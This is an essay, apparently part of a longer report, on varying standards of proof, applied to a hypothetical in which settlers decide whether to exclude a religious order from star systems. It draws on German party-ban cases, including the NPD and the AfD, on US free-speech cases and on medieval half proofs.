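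In *The Case for Varying Standards of Proof* (2019), Ribeiro defends using more varied standards of proof on grounds of welfare, fairness and distribution. One objection is that nobody has the data to set so many standards. He replies that they can be imperfect generalisations until better data are available. Others say that the law already adjusts the balance of errors by adding or removing grounds for a legal claim, a method that resembles Teichman's lesser offences. Ribeiro thinks this works less well than varying the standard itself.

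Ross accepts that standards should vary but rejects this way of setting them. If the aim is only to minimise expected harm, a court might convict someone of murder on weaker evidence than it needs for petty theft, perhaps even when he is more likely innocent than guilty. Walen also finds that this approach sometimes leads to standards well below 50 per cent. He argues that punishment then becomes a pretext for locking up people who might be dangerous.

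As Ross explains, English law long required two eyewitnesses to convict someone of treason, but not of other crimes. The punishment for treason was also especially gruesome. The US Constitution still requires two witnesses. Lillquist's reasoning would seem to favour making treason easier to prove, because it threatens the whole state, but rulers also have obvious reasons to misuse the charge.

The settlers would have a similar problem. If a worse accusation needs less proof, anyone who wants the order's worlds has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the evidence gives a 0.6 probability that the order would do the harm in the original table, which is too low for exclusion. A rival then alleges ten times as much harm, and the settlers think this accusation has a 0.5 probability of being true. That probability is high enough to exclude the order, even though they find the new accusation less believable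 than the old one. The calculation is correct if the probabilities are, but people are probably bad at telling whether an extreme accusation has a probability of 0.5 or 0.05.

### Why Ross thinks a conviction requires belief

Ross begins by noting that when a court convicts someone of a crime such as theft or assault, it finds that he was morally to blame. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people shouldn't blame someone unless they believe outright that he did it, and that a probability isn't enough. For example, if 75 per cent of the people at a concert got in without paying, that alone doesn't entitle you to blame any particular person there.

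A court isn't a person, though, and a legislature can change the standard of proof. Ross therefore needs a reason to apply the rules for personal blame to verdicts. He argues that criminal courts investigate on behalf of the community. People can't examine every case themselves, so they need to trust that the court convicts only when they would have reached the same conclusion from the evidence. If they still considered someone's guilt an open question after the verdict, they could hardly punish him wholeheartedly. Ross concludes that a guilty verdict requires evidence strong enough for a rational observer to believe the accused is guilty.

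This is a floor under the standard of proof for every crime. Above the floor, Ross lets the standard rise with the harm that a mistake would do to the accused. He thinks that the evidence needed for rational belief depends on the stakes. For example, you should check a meal more carefully for nuts if your guest has a fatal allergy. If one country cuts off a thief's hand and another only fines him, judges in the first should require stronger evidence of theft. (Ross cites jury studies that seem to fit this pattern, but he regards the research as shaky.)

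A wrongful acquittal can also do great harm, which raises the objection that the same reasoning should sometimes lower the standard. Ross considers someone accused of sexual wrongdoing on evidence too weak to justify believing the accusation. The danger of missing a real offender is a good reason to look at the evidence again. But if the evidence is still too weak, Ross thinks that the danger can't justify blaming the accused.

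Under his rule, therefore, a harsher punishment can raise the standard of proof, but a high reoffending rate can't lower it. The rule would also stop the settlers' rivals from lowering the standard by exaggerating the harm.

Ross's floor is hard to translate into a probability, because he doesn't think a high probability always justifies belief. Suppose nine out of ten past orders with similar scriptures tortured apostates. This might give the religious order a 0.9 probability of being abhorrent before anyone examined it. On Ross's view, the settlers would still need evidence about this particular order before they could condemn it.

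Suppose, however, that they set the floor at 0.8. With the original losses, it would make no difference, because exclusion already needs 0.9. With the tenfold losses, it would raise the threshold from 0.47 to 0.8, and the order, at 0.6, would get a supervised half share instead of nothing. The expected loss would rise from 124 to 196, because the expected harm to the order's victims would increase by 180, while the expected loss to the order, which may be harmless, would fall by only 108. Ross's floor therefore raises the expected loss most when the possible harm is extreme, which is also when it protects the accused the most.

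Walen had already criticised the idea that belief sets a minimum standard. An American civil jury can find someone liable on a preponderance of the evidence, so it isn't clear why believing someone guilty should demand so much more. He also suspects that talk of belief comforts jurors by hiding the risk they are taking with an innocent person's life. In Buchak's example, either a man or a woman must have stolen a phone, and even if men commit 90 per cent of phone thefts, that isn't enough to convict the man. Walen thinks the case lacks evidence about the individual, and that a court with such evidence should still ask how likely guilt is.

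Ross's account of why communities need courts is a better answer than insisting that blaming someone means believing he is guilty. But the account depends on what people expect from a verdict. If everyone understood a conviction to mean that the defendant was about 70 per cent likely to be guilty, the verdict wouldn't mislead anyone. It would still be strange to tell a prisoner that he deserved his punishment and that he might well be innocent.

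Walen reaches a similar rule without requiring belief. He compares desert to a switch. Preventing future crimes can be a reason to punish someone, but only after the state has established that he deserves punishment. When setting the standard of proof, the state should therefore weigh the value of giving a guilty person what he deserves against the harm of punishing an innocent one, and ignore the crimes that a conviction might prevent. Walen thinks this leads to a high standard, but not the highest possible. The settlers can't simply copy his rule, though, because the order hasn't yet committed the crime they fear. If exclusion were a punishment for torture, even perfect evidence about the order's intentions wouldn't establish that the order deserved it.

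### Is exclusion blame or precaution?

Ross thinks a serious risk can justify protecting yourself from someone you have no right to blame. He calls this hedging. For example, you might avoid being alone with someone after a worrying but unproved allegation. Ross points out that a serious allegation of sexual abuse can also disqualify people from many jobs, even after a criminal court has acquitted them. Hedging requires only some probability of danger, which can be lower if the danger is greater.

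The best reason to treat exclusion as a precaution is that its justification doesn't depend on blame. Suppose everyone in the order grew up with its doctrine and never had a real chance to question it. The settlers might decide that the members were blameless and still refuse to give them worlds on which to torture people, because apostates would suffer just as much. If exclusion were only a form of blame, the settlers would have no reason to exclude blameless members.

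On this reading, Ross's floor doesn't protect the order. Exclusion would be more like his example of quarantine, and the settlers could use the threshold of 0.47 and the statistics about similar orders. The danger is that they would keep taking precautions against the same kinds of people. Ross notes that repeated hedging can become oppressive for groups that others often view with suspicion. A religious minority might lose a little in each decision and never get the chance to answer an accusation.

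The main reason to treat exclusion as condemnation is its effect on the people excluded. Quarantining a patient implies nothing about his character, and he is as eager as anyone to get rid of the virus. The members of the order, by contrast, live by their values, and an official finding would publicly mark those values as abhorrent. Other groups might then refuse to trade with them or let them live nearby. Such stigma was one of the Supreme Court's reasons for its decision in *Winship*, although Walen recounts that two dissenting justices thought the criminal standard unnecessary because juvenile courts were supposed to be more benevolent than criminal ones.

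Permanent exclusion also settles the question in practice, because after a few generations nobody will want to reopen the division. Ross's concern about trust therefore applies to the settlers too. If most of them don't believe the order is abhorrent, they will see a group lose everything because of a doubt and may wonder whether they will be next.

The argument from precaution seems more convincing on why the settlers would act, while the argument from condemnation is more convincing on what a public and permanent exclusion would do. But the settlers could withhold the order's worlds without declaring its values abhorrent, review the decision regularly and let the order go once the danger had passed. They could take this precaution at a probability too low to justify condemnation. A permanent exclusion with a public finding against the order should have to meet both Ross's floor and the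 threshold from the loss table.

This matters most when the possible harm is vast. Handing star systems to a group with a 0.75 probability of torturing trillions of people, just because the evidence didn't yet support outright belief, would be absurd. Ross's argument doesn't require that, because it limits only when the settlers may condemn the order, and they may still protect its possible victims. But the distinction would be worthless if they renewed the precaution forever without looking at new evidence.

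The milder treatments depend on this distinction too. If every restriction condemned a group, every restriction would have to meet the floor. With a floor of 0.8, the order would keep its full share without supervision, and the expected loss would be 600 with the tenfold losses. Inspectors can act on weaker evidence only if the society treats inspection as a precaution and doesn't use it to brand people as monsters.

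### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Exclusion is serious partly because it can be permanent. Suppose the loss of 310 in the original table assumes that the settlers would correct a wrongful exclusion, on average, halfway through the period. If nobody could ever correct it, the loss might double to 620. Moving from a supervised half share to exclusion would then add a loss of 580 if the group was acceptable and still avoid a loss of 30 if it was abhorrent. The threshold for exclusion would rise from 0.9 to 580/610, or about 0.95.

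With the tenfold losses from an abhorrent group, the same change would raise the threshold from 0.47 to about 0.66, so the religious order, at 0.6, would get a supervised half share instead of nothing. Irreversibility can therefore matter more when the possible harm is extreme, because the threshold then falls in a range where evidence is more often uncertain.

Capital punishment raises the same issue. Walen supposes that wrongly executing someone is ten times as bad as wrongly imprisoning him, which raises his estimate of the threshold from 75 to 97 per cent. But he also mentions studies that claim each execution deters between 3 and 18 murders. If those studies were right, acquitting a guilty person could also lead to deaths, which are as irreversible as a wrongful execution.

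Wrongful inclusion can also be irreversible. Once the order's ships have left, the settlers may be unable to recall them, and no later decision can undo an apostate's suffering. If permanence doubled both the original losses from an abhorrent group and the loss from wrongful exclusion, the threshold for exclusion would be 580/640, or about 0.91, almost the same as the original 0.9. So the permanence of exclusion doesn't by itself justify stronger proof. The settlers also have to ask how much of the harm from inclusion they could later stop.

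A delay can avoid both kinds of permanence. Suppose the settlers could withhold the order's worlds for a generation while they investigated. This would add a loss of 20 if the order was acceptable and nothing if it was abhorrent. With a 0.6 probability that the order is abhorrent, the expected loss from the delay is 8. On the original figures, settling the question would save 34, so the delay is worthwhile if it has more than about a 24 per cent chance of settling it, even if it otherwise reveals nothing.

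The settlers would need to repeat the calculation before every extension, because the chance of learning something new will probably fall. If a harmless order loses 20 with each delay, sixteen delays would add up to a greater loss than the wrongful exclusion in the original table.

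## How do states grade proof when they restrict political doctrines?

Some democracies restrict political parties because of what the parties would do with power. Germany does this in steps of increasing severity, each with its own conditions, so its system is probably the closest existing one to a graded scheme for value systems.

### Rawls on tolerating the intolerant

In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls considers a sect that enjoys religious freedom but would deny it to others if it could. He thinks people can complain only about violations of principles they accept, so the sect has no right to complain about being restricted. But he says this alone doesn't justify restricting it, and the tolerant may do so only if they sincerely and with reason believe that their own security and that of the institutions of liberty are in danger.

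The demand for sincerity bars the settlers from citing a danger they don't believe in to get the order's worlds. The demand for reasons concerns evidence. In section 34, Rawls says that a government may limit freedom of conscience only on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept, such as ordinary observation. He contrasts this with Thomas Aquinas, who defended the death penalty for heretics on the ground that heresy corrupts the soul, a claim that only the faithful have any reason to believe. The settlers likewise couldn't justify excluding the order by saying that their own scriptures call its members damned.

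Rawls doesn't say how probable the danger must be, and a belief held "with reason" could be anything from a sensible suspicion to near certainty. Nor does he distinguish between mild and severe restrictions. He expects the danger to be rare because people who live under just institutions tend to become loyal to them. A small sect will therefore probably grow more tolerant, unless it starts out very strong or expands too fast for this to happen. This is less reassuring about the order, because its members trade and argue with outsiders on Earth but would mostly meet each other in their own star systems.

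### Four steps in Germany

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows the state to act against parties that oppose the "free democratic basic order". The Federal Constitutional Court (2017) deliberately limited this phrase to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party may campaign for a constitutional monarchy or for abolishing the federal states, because free democracies can exist without a president or a federal system. The settlers would need this kind of list of abhorrent aims, drawn up in advance.

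| Step | Restriction | What the state must show | How firmly | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation as a suspected case | Surveillance, which the agency may announce publicly | The party pursues efforts against the basic order | Factual indications | The intelligence agency, with review by administrative courts |
| Classification as confirmed extremist | Closer surveillance and a more damaging label | Such efforts characterise the party as a whole | Sufficient certainty | The intelligence agency, with review by administrative courts |
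| Loss of state funding, Article 21(3) | No public money for six years | The party is working systematically to undermine or abolish the basic order | The judges' conviction | The Federal Constitutional Court |
| Ban, Article 21(2) | Dissolution, usually with loss of assets, and no successor organisations | The party is doing this and might succeed | The judges' conviction | The Federal Constitutional Court |

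Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, translates the German term for a suspected case as a "subject of extended investigation to verify a suspicion". The higher administrative court in Münster set out the standard of proof for such cases in a 2024 case about the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). According to Humanistische Union's *Das Oberverwaltungsgericht für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen hat gegen die AfD entschieden*, the court held that suspicion requires more than conjecture, but that evidence sufficient for suspicion doesn't necessarily prove extremism. Once there are factual indications of extremism, the agency has to observe the party and can choose only how intensively and by what means (OVG NRW, 2024).

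The next classification, confirmed extremist, changes the restriction less than its name suggests. Anews' *German court blocks intelligence agency from labeling AfD as extremist* (2026) lists monitoring communications and recruiting informants among the powers it would bring. But ZDFheute's *Bayerischer Verfassungsschutz darf AfD beobachten* reports that Bavaria's agency has used intelligence methods to observe the AfD on suspicion since 2022. A court found the indications weighty enough for the agency to inform the public. Confirmation may justify more intrusive surveillance, but much of its added effect seems to be stigma.

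The Constitutional Court decides on funding and bans, and only the federal government and the two legislative chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, can ask it to. For both sanctions, the judges must be convinced by the evidence, and two thirds of the eight-member senate must vote against the party. The required certainty is therefore the same for a ban as for a loss of funding, but the state must prove more to obtain a ban.

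### A party too weak to ban

The extra requirement comes from the case of the National Democratic Party (NPD), which wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people. The Bundesrat applied for a ban in 2013. In 2017 the judges unanimously found that the party meant to abolish the free democratic basic order and was working systematically towards that aim. They still refused to ban it, because they saw no specific and weighty indications that it might succeed. German lawyers call this prospect of success "potentiality".

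The party had won 1.3 per cent of the vote in the previous federal election and held no seats in any state parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) adds that it had fewer than 6,000 members and that the parties in the federal and state parliaments wouldn't work with it. It dominated one tiny village, Jamel, but the judges thought this too unusual to generalise from.

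The potentiality requirement is easy for a larger party to meet. The state has to show only that success is possible. The judges rejected waiting until success is probable, because the Basic Law's drafters wanted to stop any new Nazi party early. As with the American rule on foster care, a judge can be certain that a party has some chance of success while thinking that it will probably fail. A party that uses force, or frightens people out of politics in even one region, will usually meet the requirement too.

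The court had taken the opposite view in 1956, when it banned the Communist Party and held that a party could be prohibited even if it had no prospect of success. The 2017 rule makes more sense if the purpose is to prevent harm, as the threshold formula shows. Suppose, using invented figures, that abolishing democracy would cause 1,000 units of harm. Banning a harmless party would cause 20 units, and banning a dangerous one would still cause 5, because the ban would narrow political debate and might create martyrs.

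| Chance that a dangerous party succeeds | Loss the ban prevents | Net benefit (B) | Threshold for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 95 | 20/115 ≈ 0.17 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 5 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | −4 | No proof is enough |

In the last row, the state should leave the party alone even if it is certain about the party's aims. The court's description of a ban as a "double-edged" weapon fits this reasoning. The example also shows that a high standard of proof isn't enough to protect a group that poses no danger to anyone. However high the settlers set the standard for exclusion, strong enough evidence of abhorrence would meet it, and they could then exclude the group.

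The judges had no sanction milder than a ban available in 2017. Once the state has proved the conditions for a ban, the court has to dissolve the party and can't ask separately whether a ban is proportionate. The court noted that only a constitutional amendment could introduce a milder sanction, and parliament passed one the same year that allowed the court to withdraw a party's state funding. The government and both chambers of parliament asked the court to use this power against the NPD in 2019, as DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party* recounts.

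In *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), the Federal Constitutional Court held that Article 21(3) requires a party to be "oriented towards" abolishing the basic order, whereas Article 21(2) requires it to "seek" this. A party can be oriented towards an aim it has no chance of achieving, so the party's chance of success doesn't matter under Article 21(3). The court still looked for planned action, and found it in the party's organisation, regular election campaigns and links with other extremists. It excluded Die Heimat ("The Homeland") from funding for six years.

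The case is a limited test of graded sanctions. Die Heimat had won 0.1 per cent of the vote in the 2021 federal election and had already lost its entitlement to public money, so the sanction mostly prevented the party from regaining it. Still, the two rulings follow a sensible order, since the same party, with the same aims, could be denied public funding but not banned.

The NPD cases also show that supervising a party can weaken the case for banning it. An earlier attempt to ban the party, begun in 2001, failed chiefly because the intelligence agencies had informants in its upper ranks (Theil 2017, *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*). A state that helps to run a party may be partly responsible for what the party says. Before the second attempt, the authorities had to withdraw their informants from the leadership, and the case could not rest essentially on material that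 informants had played a crucial part in writing. If the settlers placed inspectors among the order's leaders, they might prevent harm but spoil the evidence they would need for exclusion.

### The AfD in late 2026

The AfD's case is almost the reverse of the NPD's. The party polls above 40 per cent in some German states, so potentiality is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a ban. The dispute is about the aims of the party as a whole.

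In May 2025 the BfV raised the AfD from a suspected case to a confirmed extremist one, saying its earlier indications had largely become certainty. Its main evidence was the party's ethnic idea of the German people, which the agency thought led the party to disparage whole groups, especially migrants and Muslims. The AfD sued, and on 26 February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne barred the agency from using or announcing the new classification until the court decides the main case (Verwaltungsgericht Köln, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen*, 2026).

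The judges found it sufficiently certain that people within the AfD were working against the basic order. But according to News.at's *Gutachten*, they didn't think the evidence showed that these efforts shaped the party enough to make it anti-constitutional overall. The settlers would similarly have to ask whether the order's leaders who mean the founding text literally speak for members who consider it an allegory.

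Germany's Constitutional Court generally attributes to a party what its leading officials and publications say, but it attributes the words of ordinary members only if they spoke in a political context and the party approved or tolerated what they said. A party also can't protect itself by leaving its real aims out of its programme. Attributing a statement to a party doesn't settle what the statement means if its wording is ambiguous. Dagens' *Court finds evidence insufficient for nationwide extremist label*, citing Der Spiegel, reports that the Cologne judges weren't convinced that the AfD's term "remigration" necessarily meant mass deportations that would include German citizens.

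The AfD therefore remains a suspected case at federal level. The Cologne court plans to hear the main case from 10 March 2027, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln will über AfD-Einstufung verhandeln* (2026). In Lower Saxony, however, the party's state branch lost an interim appeal against its own upgraded classification, as reported in Rundschau Online's *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos* (2026). The authorities can thus treat one branch more severely than the national party, and they could likewise treat one community more severely than the order it belongs to.

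Nobody seems to have applied for a ban on the AfD. On 18 October 2026, campaigners were still calling for an application in AfDexit's *AfD-Verbot* (2026). A motion by 113 members of the Bundestag had lapsed without a vote when the previous parliament ended. In September 2026, Social Democratic leaders in Germany's parliaments asked for a joint federal and state working group that year, but Chancellor Friedrich Merz remained sceptical and called the legal hurdles very high, according to Deutschlandfunk's *AfD-Verbot* (2026).

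Lawyers disagree about whether a ban on the AfD would clear those hurdles. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a campaigning legal organisation, analysed more than three million records and concluded in 2026 that a ban would probably succeed. It argued that no faction within the AfD still publicly and consistently opposes the radicals, which addresses the Cologne judges' doubt about the party as a whole. Henrich reports in *Warum so viele Juristen ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren fordern* that more than 1,000 jurists then signed an open letter calling for an application. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, advised against one because the legal conditions would be hard to prove.

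Angela Furmaniak, who chairs the association behind the letter, doesn't think the AfD's popularity counts against a ban. Under the threshold formula, popularity raises the benefit of banning a dangerous party, because the party is more likely to succeed, but it also means a mistaken ban would deprive more voters of their party. These effects may cancel out.

### How close must the danger be?

The European Court of Human Rights reviews party bans across Europe. In *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003), it considered the ban on an Islamist party that had won about 22 per cent of the vote in 1995 and then led a coalition government. Turkey's Constitutional Court had dissolved the party in 1998 and barred several of its leaders from party politics for five years. These leaders had spoken in favour of Islamic law and of separate legal systems for different religious communities, and some had left open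 the use of force, though none of this was in the party's programme.

The European judges unanimously accepted the ban. They asked whether there was plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent risk to democracy, whether the leaders' words counted as the party's own, and whether those words amounted to a plan for an undemocratic society. A state didn't have to wait for a party to take power and begin carrying out such a plan. The judges were reviewing a national court's decision, so "plausible evidence" isn't equivalent to the standard of proof at a trial.

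Germany's Constitutional Court thinks its test satisfies these requirements. Some legal scholars had read the word "imminent" to mean that a party must be close to success before a state can ban it. The German judges replied that the European court allows preventive bans and gives each country some freedom over timing, especially in light of its history. That may be right, but Refah was already in government, so the Refah case only weakly supports banning a party that merely has some chance of winning.

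American judges began with a test that works much like the threshold formula. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), eleven leaders of the Communist Party appealed their convictions for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson asked whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justified the restriction on speech. He took this test from Judge Learned Hand, who had heard the case in a lower court.

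Vinson also thought that the government could act against a revolt doomed by lack of numbers, and the German judges took a similar position in 1956. Justice William Douglas objected in dissent that American communists had almost no following, and that judges shouldn't assume a danger without evidence. The trial judge had decided, as a matter of law, that the danger was great enough. The jurors needed proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendants had conspired, but they never had to decide how likely a revolution was.

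The Supreme Court replaced this approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had talked at a filmed rally about possible revenge against the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, but the Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state could punish such advocacy only if the speaker aimed to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. An American prosecutor therefore can't make up for a remote danger by arguing that the possible harm is enormous.

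Under that rule the order could preach eternal torture freely. The settlers might reply that imminence is a poor test when the ships leave long before any harm occurs. *Brandenburg* also protects speech, whereas the settlers would be refusing resources. But the case shows how a court can resist the exaggerated accusations that make a pure weighing of harms easy to misuse.

### More certainty or a different claim

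Germany varies the degree of proof mainly for its mildest restrictions. Classifying a party as confirmed extremist requires stronger evidence than classifying it as suspected extremist, though the claim also changes somewhat, from efforts by the party to the character of the party as a whole. For harsher restrictions, the state must prove additional facts. In the United States, the change from *Dennis* to *Brandenburg* also altered what a prosecutor had to prove, while the standard remained proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

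This difference matters less in the settlers' calculation than in court. The expected harm from leaving a party alone is the probability that it has dangerous aims, multiplied by its chance of success and by the harm it would do. A judge who followed this reasoning would treat a party that certainly has dangerous aims and has a 1 per cent chance of success the same as one with a 10 per cent chance of having those aims and a 10 per cent chance of success. German law could ban the first party but not the second, because under German law a large danger can't make up for weak evidence about aims.

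This asymmetry makes sense because a ban publicly condemns the party's aims, so the court should be convinced that the party has them, as Ross's account of blame would require. Potentiality is about how much harm condemnation would prevent, and even a small chance can matter for that. The German example therefore supports accepting weaker proof for watching a group, but it gives little support for taking part of a group's share on a preponderance of the evidence and requiring stronger proof of the same claim to take the rest.

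Turkey has graded sanctions for the same conduct. In 2008 its Constitutional Court considered banning the governing Justice and Development Party, which former Refah politicians had helped to found. Ten of the eleven judges found that the party had become a centre of anti-secular activity, but only six voted to ban it, one fewer than the law required. The party lost half of its annual state funding instead. The four judges who preferred this lesser penalty agreed about the wrongdoing but thought it too minor for a ban, so even here the judges disagreed mostly about how serious the conduct was rather than how certain the proof was.

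### Should democracies restrict parties at all?

Defenders of such restrictions usually begin with the Nazis, who used elections and parliamentary seats to gain the power to abolish both. In 1937 the exiled German lawyer Karl Loewenstein argued that democracies had to become "militant" and restrict movements that exploited democratic freedoms to destroy democracy. The German Constitutional Court similarly reasons that freedom doesn't include the freedom to abolish the conditions that make everyone free, and that there are a few basic principles that no majority should be able to change.

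The jurist Hans Kelsen had argued the opposite in 1932, when German democracy was close to collapse. He thought democrats who used force against the will of the people would already have given up democracy, and that they should stay loyal to it even as it failed. This position is consistent but hard to accept on behalf of people who would die under the next government. It also seems to assume that a majority has chosen to end democracy, but the Nazis never won a majority of votes in a free national election.

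A better objection is that, in Germany, only bodies controlled largely by a party's competitors can ask for a ban, and those competitors stand to gain its voters. The order has the same problem with rivals who want its worlds. Germany's main protection is that independent judges decide, and the NPD judgment is good evidence that they can refuse to ban even a widely despised party.

It is also unclear how well bans work. Former members of Refah founded a party that won Turkey's 2002 election, shortly before the European judges approved the ban. Critics can say the ban achieved nothing, but defenders can reply that the new party at first presented itself as far more moderate, perhaps because its founders had learned what would get it banned. If the party was only being more careful about what it said, the ban made its aims harder to prove.

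### How a party differs from a value system

Germany's Constitutional Court insists that a ban applies to an organisation that actively fights the basic order. The ban doesn't forbid anyone to hold or express an opinion, and former members can still vote and argue for what they believe. Total exclusion would go much further, because it would leave everyone who holds a value system without resources to live by it, including those who never supported its leaders' plans.

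Parties are also easier to judge than value systems, because they have programmes, officials and election results that courts can use to decide which statements count as the party's own. A value system may have no leaders, and people can hold it for different reasons. If a thousand people share an ethical view and two of them plan an atrocity in its name, it isn't obvious what would make the plan part of the view.

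Potentiality also applies differently to the order. The NPD could abolish democracy only by gaining power over people who had rejected it, so its unpopularity protected everyone. But the order needs no votes to torture apostates on its own worlds. Granting it a share would give it the means it now lacks, so the settlers couldn't argue that it was too weak to be dangerous.

The right comparison also depends on whether the order already has a claim to some of the star systems. If the systems belong to everyone until the settlers hand them out, refusing the order a share resembles withholding a subsidy from a party, which Germany can do without proving that the party might succeed. If the order already has an equal claim to some of them, refusal is more like dissolving a party and seizing its assets. The order would certainly argue that it has such a claim, and the settlers accepted that when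 they agreed to divide the stars among the claimants.

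## Can graded standards contradict or undermine one another?

The religious order might find its treatment baffling. Suppose the probability that its values are abhorrent is 0.6. Under the original thresholds, that is enough for the settlers to take half its worlds, which requires 0.5, but not the rest, which requires 0.9. The settlers therefore treat the same claim as proved for one purpose and not for the other. Yet half is the wrong share either way, since the order should have nothing if its values are abhorrent and its full share if they aren't.

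A claim can be proved for one decision and not for another without contradiction, because "proved" here means only that the evidence is strong enough for the decision at hand, not that the claim is true. American courts already accept this under the Indian Child Welfare Act, where a finding can justify foster care without justifying the termination of parental rights. The settlers should say that they have proved the claim "for the purpose of halving the share".

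Suppose the settlers drop the qualification and record the order as abhorrent after the hearing about its half share. Ten years later, another tribunal considers excluding the order. If that tribunal treats the record as settling the question, it will exclude the order on evidence that reached only 0.6, and the lower standard will have replaced the higher one. The settlers should therefore pass on the evidence and their estimate without the label "abhorrent".

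A single high standard can also produce ambiguous labels. Laudan (2010) argues in *Need verdicts come in pairs?* that the criminal standard is so demanding that an acquittal is highly ambiguous. The jurors may have thought the defendant innocent or very probably guilty, which is hard on people who are innocent and unhelpful to everyone else. If exclusion were the settlers' only restriction, a group at 0.05 and a group at 0.89 would receive the same verdict. With four treatments, the first group gets a full share without inspectors and the second doesn't, so outsiders can tell them apart.

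### Blame by halves

The story of Roger, whose school principal shortens his detention because he might have an alibi, is part of a wider argument against middle verdicts. Smith argues that evidence determines whether you blame someone at all, but how much you blame them depends on what they did. A second witness might make you more confident that Roger defaced the textbooks but wouldn't make you blame him more. You would blame him more if you learned that the school couldn't easily replace the books before the exams, and less if someone had forced him to do it.

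You could still blame Roger weakly, about as much as you would blame someone for stealing a pen. If he is innocent, that is better than blaming him fully, and if he is guilty, it is better than not blaming him. The calculation that favours middle verdicts should therefore sometimes favour weak blame too. Smith finds this so hard to accept that he suspects a mistake in the calculation. One possibility he mentions is that moral limits on what we may do to people take priority over expected value.

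Buchak makes a similar point in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* about credence, which is how probable someone thinks a claim is. If I am 99 per cent sure that you stole a candy bar, I should feel slightly indignant. If I think there is a 20 per cent chance that you stole from a hungry orphan, I shouldn't feel indignant at all, even if the expected amount of blame you deserve is much higher.

People sometimes seem to blame by degrees. For example, you might be only mildly annoyed with a colleague who missed a meeting, because she may have a good excuse. Buchak suggests comparing her with a colleague who came late but certainly has no excuse. If blame depended on probability, some degree of lateness should make you feel the same about both. That doesn't seem to me to describe most people, who would blame the absent colleague more while wondering whether they should blame her at all.

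American death-penalty cases are harder for Smith to explain. *Conviction Without Conviction* (Fisher, 2012) describes how jurors who have convicted someone of murder may still spare his life because of residual doubt, meaning doubt too slight to prevent a conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1988 that a defendant has no constitutional right to have the judge tell jurors about this option, but jurors can still use it. Those who do are acting roughly as Roger's principal did, yet hardly anyone thinks it absurd. This is probably because they want to leave time for someone to discover a mistake, and don't blame the murderer any less. Doubt can therefore be a good reason for milder treatment when the treatment has some purpose besides blame.

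In *Author's replies*, Picinali (2024) responds to several critics of his middle verdict, including Smith and the legal philosopher Antony Duff. In Duff's theory, a criminal trial calls someone to answer a charge of wrongdoing, and a conviction censures him for it. A court can't censure a defendant for having a 0.8 probability of guilt. Picinali's general answer to such theories is that a middle verdict doesn't censure anyone, because it is a statement about the evidence and not about what the defendant did. This answer works fairly well for his conditional acquittal, which only leaves open another trial, but badly for half a prison sentence, since prison is hard to separate from censure whatever the verdict is called.

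Picinali also answers the objection that middle verdicts violate the presumption of innocence. According to Leverick, he derives the presumption from a principle of inertia, which requires anyone who wants to change the existing state of affairs to give sufficient reasons. If there are sufficient moral reasons for a mild restriction, the presumption can't forbid it. This argument helps the settlers less, because nobody owns any star systems yet and inertia alone would leave them all empty. The principle protects the order only if the order's equal claim to the star systems already counts as something it can lose.

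So the blame objection defeats half-punishments, but the settlers' restrictions are supposed to be precautions, though they might not feel like precautions. In one of Buchak's examples, a shopkeeper considers watching a teenager closely because so many teenagers shoplift. This might well protect his stock, but it also seems close to judging her untrustworthy, and Buchak thinks that is why we feel torn about it. The settlers' inspectors would put the order in the same position as the teenager.

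In *Who Must Presume Whom to be Innocent of What?*, Duff (2013) considers a presumption of innocence outside the courtroom, based on a general trust between citizens. Some circumstances can qualify this trust without defeating it. Supervision could be a qualified form of trust if the order kept its ordinary standing, so that its members could trade, travel and challenge the evidence like anyone else. Inspection would be hard to distinguish from blame if it led other groups to shun them.

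If milder restrictions need only a probability and a condemning exclusion also needs outright belief, exclusion could, oddly, be justified in one case but not in another where the probability is higher. Buchak argues that belief and credence depend on different features of the evidence. A court would probably reject a claim against a bus company if the only evidence was that the company ran 80 per cent of the blue buses in town. It might well accept a claim based on an eyewitness who is right 75 per cent of the time, although the probability is lower.

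Suppose letters between the order's leaders lead the settlers to assign a probability of 0.92 to the order being abhorrent. They then discover that the letters are forgeries, but also that 95 per cent of orders with the same scripture have tortured apostates. The probability rises to 0.95, which strengthens the case for supervision, but the settlers can no longer justify condemnation because they have no evidence about this order in particular. The standards don't contradict each other, but the settlers can't describe the whole scheme with a single row of numbers.

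### Europe's half-proofs

European judges once graded punishment by the strength of the evidence. Under Romano-canon law, which medieval scholars built from Roman and church law, full proof of a serious crime required two witnesses or a confession. Fisher explains that one witness, or two who weren't credible enough, could amount to half proof and justify a milder punishment. She quotes the philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that "slight evidence of a serious crime marked someone as slightly criminal". Smith worries about this same confusion, in which doubt about whether someone is guilty becomes a degree of guilt.

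Worse, half proof could allow a judge in serious cases to order torture, and the suspect's confession could then complete the proof. The lower standard thus let judges manufacture the evidence that the higher one required.

The settlers could do something similar without torturing anyone. Suppose they supervise the order and say that the inspectors will leave once its leaders admit what their scripture really means. Under this pressure, 70 per cent of abhorrent groups and 50 per cent of acceptable ones might confess. A confession would then raise the probability of abhorrence from 0.6 to only about 0.68, but a tribunal that took confessions at face value might think it had proof beyond reasonable doubt. The settlers should discount anything a group admits in order to escape a milder restriction, or refuse to use it to justify a harsher one.

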